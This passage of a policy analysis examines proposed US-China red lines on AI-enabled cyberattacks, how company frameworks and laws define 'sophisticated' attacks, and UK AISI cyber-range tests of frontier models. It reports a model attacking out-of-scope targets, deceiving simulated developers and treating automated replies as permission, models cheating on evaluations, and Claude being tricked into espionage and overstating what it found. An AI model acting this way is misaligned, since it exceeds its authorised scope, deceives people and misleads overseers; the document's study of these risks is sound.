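Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, says the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism and "define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations", as well as around biosecurity, model theft and other matters. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase can deliver. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which draws on Triolo's work, is more cautious. Over one to two years, it predicts a mixture of expert channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than an arms control treaty or a purely technical exchange. These efforts would begin with risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyber security.

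According to the roadmap, the people in both countries who can evaluate a frontier model usually lack the authority to act on the result, and the agencies with that authority lack the expertise. If the two presidents agreed on a red line now, neither government would have a settled institution to decide whether a model had crossed it.

Cyber security may be an awkward place to start even a technical exchange. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified test to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities, because publishing the threshold could reveal how the United States attacks and defends. American officials can hardly explain that test to their Chinese counterparts. The roadmap suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be easier to discuss.

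### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The only earlier round of government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, produced little. Several American accounts blame China for sending diplomats to meet technical experts, and one specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said Beijing had mainly wanted to gather information. The Asia Society roadmap, however, says both sides staffed the channel with generalists.

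Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue. The summit produced no joint statement on AI, no specific project and no new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. When reporters asked which safeguards he had discussed, Trump answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no such standard exists.

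Details were still scarce as the next summit approached. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, noted that Chinese state media had accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. After the two leaders met in September, a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

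Such a channel could still be useful. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. A prohibition would not provide a way to do that. The channel would help less in the hypothetical blackout, because the victim would have good reason to doubt a government that denied involvement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on lessons from the two countries' military maritime consultations. In their view, such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

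On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither VOA nor the Straits Times mentions a dialogue session that was due by November. Trump said at the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

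Bessent did not mention cyber operations, which the two versions would treat very differently. One would require a human to take part in any military decision, so an army could not let an agent choose its own route through a utility's network. The other would require human involvement only in launching a major operation, so an officer could give the agent its target and leave it to work alone, much as the criminals did in October. Either version might miss operations by civilian intelligence services, which are arguably not military, and intrusions that prepare for a later attack, which are arguably not major.

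Even the broader version would not protect the power grid, because it concerns who makes the decision. A general who personally ordered a blackout of two million people would comply with it but would violate a conduct ban.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on the machine's recommendations. In May, RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) urged Trump to put the 2024 nuclear commitment in writing and make it verifiable. Six months later, the two governments appear to have reached another oral understanding in addition to the 2024 one.

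### The autonomous weapons talks

Opponents of a cyber red line can point to the Geneva talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

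The result fits the claim that military powers protect the capabilities they value, but the procedure makes it hard to interpret. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one determined country can stop the rest, and campaigners say that most countries supported work towards a treaty. An agreement between the United States and China would need only those two countries to consent, but a cyber ban negotiated in the UN's Global Mechanism would also require consensus.

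Armies want autonomous weapons to fight other armies, and there is no agreed norm against using them that way. By contrast, states have already accepted, at least as a voluntary commitment, that they should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, so a ban on such conduct would have an existing norm to build on. But secrecy could make that ban harder to achieve. Soldiers can recover a drone from a battlefield and examine it, whereas cyber operations go on quietly in peacetime, and a government that wants to keep them may never have to defend them in public.

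### What supporters reply

Supporters of a prohibition answer that enemies have limited their weapons before. Dahinden (2022), in *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, notes that nuclear technology was also once new and hard to assess, and that comprehensive agreements were not possible at first. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* adds that policing secret nuclear work in a country as large as the Soviet Union once looked daunting. Better sensors helped only once negotiators designed agreements around what the sensors could detect. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on monitoring methods.

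McGuire answers that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. Nine months later they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have had no such experience, and Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire slightly overstates the history, since both superpowers signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. But neither had much to give up in Antarctica, so the treaty is weak evidence that states would restrict a weapon they already use. The precedents show that distrust alone does not rule out an agreement, though they give no reason to think one on AI is close.

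The other reply is that both governments fear attackers neither of them controls. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. An expert quoted in China Daily (2026) wants emergency channels for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems and shared information about threats to hospitals and power grids. Bessent described the purpose of the May protocol in similar terms, and even McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of certain dangerous models. Part of the worry, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, is that AI could let people with little skill run highly coordinated operations. An attack on one country can also hurt the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing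 would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic.

This is the better reply, because it does not require either government to trust the other's intentions. But it supports a rule that keeps capable models away from criminals, not one that makes states give up their own, which fear of criminals gives them no particular reason to do. Two states could agree to prosecute attackers, warn each other and restrict the release of dangerous models while their intelligence services carried on as before. The Global Call's example would fit such an agreement quite well because it prohibits only "uncontrolled release", whereas the Beijing scientists' ban covers any system able to attack and would not fit. Even the easier agreement would have to deal with open-weight models. China's leading developers publish most of their models with open weights, and MacCarthy and Schonander think pressing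 China to stop would be a mistake.

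## What counts as a sophisticated attack on a critical system

A rule that keeps dangerous models away from criminals must define which models are dangerous. Many current texts depend on whether a model could enable a "sophisticated" attack or an attack on a "critical" system. Neither word has a settled meaning, and a drafter who chooses badly could leave out attacks that most people would want a red line to cover.

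### Five meanings of "sophisticated"

Engineers usually call an attack sophisticated if it is technically difficult, so they would count one that combines several zero-days but not one that uses a stolen password. Others judge sophistication by the attacker's resources, how much of the attack ran without human direction, how well the target was defended, or how much harm the attack did.

Attacks often have some of these features without the others. Stuxnet used four zero-days and required detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant, but it wrecked only about 1,000 centrifuges and killed nobody. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and Nvidia, two well-defended companies, largely by tricking or paying people for access. The criminals in the hypothetical blackout had few resources of their own and contributed only an account and a goal, but their attack was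 highly autonomous and did a lot of harm.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, makes a rare attempt to quantify an attacker's resources. It describes a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks and who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code uses this description to define which thieves a developer's security must keep out, rather than to identify dangerous models.

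The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write threat scenarios that separately state the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. That is good advice for treaty drafters too, since "sophisticated" could refer to almost any of these.

AI also makes technical difficulty an unstable standard. An attack that used to take specialists months becomes routine if a model lets anyone with an account carry it out. A definition based on current practice would then stop counting the attack as sophisticated just as it became common. Some companies avoid this by fixing the point of comparison. OpenAI asks whether an outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI.

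### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High, one of its two cyber levels, if the model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale. A model could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The rating therefore depends mainly on autonomy and the target's defences, and an attack can qualify without being technically original.

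OpenAI's Critical threshold is much more demanding. A model reaches it either by finding zero-days of every severity in a wide range of well-protected "critical systems" and writing working exploits for them with no human help, or by devising and carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI stresses novelty because new kinds of attack are unpredictable and scarce, and so generally the most serious.

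OpenAI has not always described High in the same way. In a later post on cyber resilience, it said High meant models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. The first criterion is stricter than the framework's definition of High and comes close to Critical. The second is looser, because a model can assist an attack without automating it. A treaty that used the term "High" would need to specify which definition applies.

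Neither the High nor the Critical level specifies an amount of harm. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but OpenAI uses that definition to decide which kinds of risk to track. Testers can therefore place a model at either level before any attack occurs and without estimating the damage the model might do.

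Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold by harm. A model crosses the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected" means that Google weighs harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion attack adds $100 million in expected harm, the same as a hundred near-certain attacks that cost $1 million each. Google can make such an estimate before release, but it gives no figure for "severe", so outsiders cannot check the result.

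The cyber threshold also applies to any attacker, so help to a government's hackers would count. Google's threshold for biological and similar weapons is limited to help for people with low to medium resources. However, Google has a lower tier for those weapons, for harm that is "significant but not severe", and has no equivalent for cyberattacks.

Google's earlier version, from May 2024, was more specific. It had one cyber level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, and another for a model that let an amateur carry out a sophisticated attack, such as disrupting national infrastructure. The current wording covers more kinds of attack but is harder to test.

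The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts access to its models largely because of what they can do in such attacks. The rows cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. A model could therefore help criminals black out a city without crossing any threshold in the company's best-known safety policy. The policy describes catastrophic risk in ordinary language, as something like an existential threat or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions such as California's to separate compliance documents. Anthropic's compliance framework for the California law does cover cyber offence.

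A 2025 framework from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "red line" to mean a developer's own threshold, not an agreement among states. The red line marks risk they consider intolerable, and a yellow line below it serves as an early warning. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while crossing the red line calls for suspending development or deployment. Evaluators consider where the model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and the ability that would make that harm possible. This approach combines several senses of "sophisticated" and can be used before release. In the laboratory's first tests, in 2025, no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but those tests came before Mythos and Astra.

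### European and American law

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. The risks they must assess include "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or greatly increasing the potential impact of an attack. The European Commission lists automated vulnerability discovery and "attack scaling" among the ways a model might do this.

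The definition covers nearly every sense of "sophisticated" but gives no number. "Barriers to entry" suggests that attackers' resources matter, "automated" suggests autonomy, and "impact" suggests harm. Under the Code, developers who are in doubt should interpret its list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm. They must assess the risk before they put a model on the market, but they set their own tiers for deciding how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the EU definition almost word for word, so the company now uses that definition alongside its own.

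California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for harm. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The attack need not be difficult or involve critical infrastructure.

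Because the law refers to a foreseeable risk, a developer has to apply the test before an attack. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and they must follow it. But the law does not prohibit the release of a model that could cause this harm, and nobody can be certain that an attack has caused more than $1 billion in harm until afterwards.

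New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments replaced much of this version with language modelled on California's law, so the two states will have essentially the same harm test.

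SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, came closer to a red line. Its cyber clause covered attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It applied to a single attack or a series, whether the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Developers can therefore apply a harm test before any harm occurs, but they have to forecast the harm.

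### What makes a system critical

National lists of critical infrastructure reflect administrative history as much as danger. The American list includes stadiums, shopping centres and casinos, so the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts was an attack on critical infrastructure under the US definition. The EU's main cyber security directive covers 18 sectors, including postal services and waste management. Singapore includes the media, and Britain added data centres in 2024. A treaty that protected whatever each country listed would therefore cover newspapers in Singapore but perhaps not in France.

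Laws also set minimum sizes for the systems they cover. A 2018 US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. Exempting smaller systems is reasonable for a village with one part-time operator. But hundreds of small systems can have the same flaw in the same equipment, and an attacker who exploited it in all of them could cut off as many people as an attack on a large city's supply.

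A sector list can also miss software that many sectors depend on. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. This was an accident, but an attacker who took control of such an update could disrupt more services than one who disabled any single power station.

OpenAI seems to accept this view. Its definition of Critical refers to "critical systems" or "hardened targets". To support its finding that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI cited expert tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It did not cite a test on a power grid or a water plant. This makes sense if browsers and operating systems are critical because so much depends on them. But a reader who took "critical systems" to mean power stations would misunderstand what the company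 had shown.

The United States has tried to define critical software by function. Its standards agency looks for properties such as special privileges on a computer or control over access to data and operational technology. This works well for operating systems and security products, but it would not obviously cover an accounting program like the one where the most expensive cyberattack on record started.

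The Future Society's summary of unacceptable cyber risks is too broad because it includes autonomous discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities in any software. It would cover a model that found one in a video game as well as a model that shut down a country's hospitals.

### Four attacks, four tests

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, found ransomware on its office computers. The criminals had got in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. As far as anyone knows, they never reached the computers that run the pumps. Colonial shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran dry.

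NotPetya began in June 2017 with an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. The American and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. The malware looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, and it spread from one network to the next without further instructions. It hit Ukrainian banks, hospitals and government offices, then companies outside Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. One of the flaws it used was in Windows, and Microsoft had released a patch three months earlier. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

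The third case is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude did most of the work.

The fourth case is hypothetical. Somebody tells an AI agent to disrupt the water supply of rural America, and it finds and disables 300 small utilities that have not repaired flaws known for years. Each utility serves 3,000 people and needs three days to recover, so 900,000 people lose their water for a total of 2.7 million person-days. If each person-day without water costs $100, the damage is $270 million.

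| Case | Difficulty | Autonomy | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Low: a stolen password | None: people ran the attack | A major fuel pipeline, though only its office computers were infected | Days of fuel shortages, no known deaths, $4.4 million ransom |
| NotPetya, 2017 | High at the start, which required taking over a trusted update; lower afterwards | Spread by itself but made no decisions | An accounting program, then companies and public services worldwide | About $10 billion |
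| GTG-1002, 2025 | Moderate: mostly common tools | High, but people chose the targets | About 30 organisations, including government agencies | Stolen data, no known disruption |
| 300 water utilities (hypothetical) | Low: known flaws | Complete once the agent has its goal | Water supply, though each utility is tiny | 900,000 people without water for three days, about $270 million |

No case scores high on all four tests. The definitions were written for AI, so applying them to Colonial Pipeline and NotPetya means imagining that the attackers had used a frontier model.

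The Colonial Pipeline attack led to Joe Biden's list of off-limits sectors, but it would fall below most of the numerical thresholds. Nobody died, and the ransom was less than half of one percent of California's $1 billion threshold. The cost to drivers and businesses was much larger, but a fuel shortage is not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property". A model able to repeat the attack would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, and whether it reached High would depend on whether a company with such an account was "reasonably hardened". The EU definition covers the target but may not cover the method.

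NotPetya's damage far exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but the attack might not meet the autonomy requirement. If a model had written the malware and officers had then released it, a court would have to decide whether the model had itself engaged in an unsupervised cyberattack. The officers would probably say that it had only written code. SB 1047 would have covered this case more clearly, at least for the damage to critical infrastructure, because it included attacks for which a model provided precise instructions as well as attacks by the model itself. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least $200 billion, or about twenty times the damage from NotPetya.

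GTG-1002 fails every test that requires a large loss of life or property. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure would not cover it either, because it was espionage. The case is still relevant to the EU definition and to OpenAI's High level, which depend on what a model makes possible.

The water attack is the most worrying omission. OpenAI's Critical level would not cover the ability to carry it out, because the utilities are not hardened and the agent needs no zero-day or novel strategy. The attack meets California's test on autonomy but not on harm. At $90 million a day, the outage would have to last more than eleven days to pass $1 billion, even if a court counted lost business as lost property. The state might also have to show that 300 break-ins were a single incident. Under SB 1047's $500 million threshold, the outage would have had to last nearly six days.

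The EU definition probably covers the water attack, since it mentions "attack scaling", though a developer could argue that nothing about the attack was sophisticated. OpenAI's High level probably covers it too, because the agent removes the need for a team of people to attack 300 places. Whether Google's threshold covers it depends on what the company means by "severe". The definitions that cover this attack are mostly the vague ones, which also leave companies the most room to decide that a model falls below the threshold.

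The rules on who must apply these definitions also leave a gap. The EU presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. An agent that exploits old, well-documented flaws may not need a model that large. The independent experts who drafted the EU chapter wanted its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, which is sensible for risks that only the best models pose, but not for attacks that exploit known flaws.

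### Harm or difficulty

One response is to drop "sophisticated" and define prohibited attacks by the harm they cause. Losing water harms a family just as much when the attack was simple. Harm also remains a consistent measure as AI improves, whereas the difficulty of a given attack changes. Courts already estimate damage and count injuries, but they have no established way to decide whether an intrusion was sophisticated.

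This argument is convincing for a conduct ban, which punishes people after the fact anyway. Pawlak and Géry's list of forbidden effects would work this way. The drafters would need to count disruption as well as deaths and property damage, or the ban would miss the Colonial attack. They would also need to add up the effects of related attacks to cover the water utilities. Finally, they would need to include serious attempts, because otherwise an attacker would have broken no rule if an engineer noticed the attack and disconnected the system in time.

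The same approach works badly for models. A regulator who waited for $1 billion in damage before restricting a model would be too late, especially if the developer had published its weights. The amount of harm also depends on luck. Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of vital data that survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the computer offline before NotPetya reached it. If that copy had been lost, the same malware would have done considerably more damage without any more skill on the attackers' part.

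Supporters of a harm test can reply that regulators should forecast harm instead of waiting for it, as SB 1047 would have required and Google says it does. This answers the objection about timing, but a developer then has to guess how many criminals will use the model, which utilities will have installed security updates and how quickly engineers will restore service. Two honest forecasters could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. They would be much more likely to agree on whether the model had broken into a simulated utility without help.

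Another reply is that smaller incidents can warn of larger ones. The Future Society argues that incidents and near misses provide evidence for refining red lines and can show where new ones are needed. The failed attempt on the Mexican water utility is such an event, and a threshold of 50 casualties would exclude it. Governments should collect reports of these incidents, but they cannot depend on them to prevent larger attacks. The WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw and disrupted British hospitals six weeks before NotPetya used the same flaw, yet many companies still had not installed the patch.

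A rule about models therefore has to measure their ability, including the difficulty of the attacks they can help with. Poorly defended targets are so common that even a modestly capable model could help someone cause serious harm. A capability ban based only on possible harm might cover a large share of the models already available, including ones anyone can download.

Testers should measure both the difficulty of the hardest exploit a model can write and the number of lightly defended sites an agent can disrupt by itself. The first measure alone is too narrow because it would miss the agent in the water case. Google's 2024 framework had something similar to the second. If many ordinary models pass that second test, banning them all would be impractical, and governments would do better to help the water utilities repair their old flaws.

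## What AI systems have done in tests and in real networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing what AI agents can do in a network without human help, and has made its tests harder as models improved. Its early tests included puzzles in which a model breaks into one system and retrieves hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

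Each puzzle tests a single skill, but an attacker trying to black out a region has to complete dozens of steps in order and recover when one fails. AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

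In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With only 10 attempts per version, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be due to chance.

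The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, make luck a less likely explanation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but the May version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had. AISI warned that the April failure did not show that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The May result needs similar caution, because it covers one simulated industrial system and real ones differ a great deal.

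Attackers whose AI system succeeds in only 30 percent of runs can try again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for two earlier Claude models. If attempts were independent, five runs with a 30 percent chance each would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network they would not be independent, since one clumsy failure might lead the owner to shut the intruder out.

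GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some sceptics cited this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. It is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it is hardly reassuring about the capability itself, because it means that two companies had such a model.

### How quickly the skills are growing

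AISI estimates the rate of progress from single tasks, not from the ranges. It records or estimates how long each task takes an expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Tasks become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

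Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI does not know whether these results mark a faster trend or a single jump, and its tasks are now too easy to settle the question. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed experts on only some of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out of the data.

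The method also understates what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to keep its results comparable over time, but it allows 100 million on the ranges. If task length doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, models would reach 20-hour tasks in early 2028. Mythos Preview finished a 20-hour range in April 2026, although with forty times as many tokens and a much lower success rate. Estimates of how close AI is to a serious attack therefore depend heavily on how much the attacker can spend and how often the attack has to work.

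### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although in July it had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

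AISI's hardened cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models received no login details, only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

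GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The criminals in the hypothetical blackout also gave an agent one goal and then waited, which now looks quite realistic, at least for an attack on an office network.

The models had some advantages that those criminals might lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, whereas the criminals would have to get around them or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which the NCSC expects in 2027. A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September or later.

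Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. His estimate is a judgment based on the security practices his agency commonly sees across many networks, not a measurement.

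### Attacks that the testers did not ask for

In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulated security test that measured whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within a defined scope. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra attacked targets outside that scope by completing a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people will install. To carry out these attacks, it created fake identities and deceived simulated developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

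AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical because of its skill at attacks, but these results concern its tendency to carry them out. Both matter for a red line. Nobody ordered these attacks, so a conduct ban that requires intent might not cover them. The percentages don't show how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off its classifiers. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. AISI still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

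### What the tests leave out

The most important omission from these tests is a security team. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, nobody tried to stop the model, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy added automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to what that protection detected.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, partly did this by giving the computers on its ranges their own defences. The models sometimes changed their attacks enough to get past these defences. But the results varied a lot from run to run, and the models left warning signs and struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in. The study concluded that current systems were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers".

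Its evidence predates Astra, which has since been much more consistent on Zero Energy. It is unclear whether Astra is also harder to detect. The NCSC said in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Haigh said in December that Zero Energy provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A team that watches its network around the clock might well notice a 15-hour intrusion, but a small utility with no night shift might not.

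Tests have also begun to use more realistic software. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, uses current commercial products with no planted flaws in its FrontierCyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lower score on medium tasks suggests it is still far from reliable against real products. Each task has a single security objective, so the scores don't measure how often a model would succeed in breaking into a company.

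AI systems have been tested less against industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, simulates a corporate and research network, so it does not test attacks on pumps or circuit breakers. Booz Allen's laboratory test included unfamiliar industrial systems, but the models started inside the perimeter.

Many plants also have physical safety systems that shut machinery down if pressure or temperature leaves a safe range. These systems are often separate from the computers that run normal operations, and staff may be able to work valves and breakers by hand. An intruder who controls those computers may therefore be unable to cause lasting damage. AISI's posts about Cooling Tower mention no safety systems or human operators, so the models' success there is weak evidence that they could overcome either.

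Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as check whether it reached the goal. Finding a shortcut through a badly built test range takes some ingenuity, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model could attack a real power company.

### GTG-1002

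Attacks on real networks have to get past defenders, but are harder to measure than tests. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002, the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built software around Anthropic's coding agent and deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. They succeeded against only a few of their targets.

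Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. It did not explain in detail how it calculated the share. The share is also a poor measure of the AI's independence, because ordinary attack software already performs thousands of actions for each one a person takes, and the few decisions people made included which organisations to attack.

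Some outside researchers also doubted the claim because Anthropic published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records, so nobody could check the account independently. Anthropic's announcement first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

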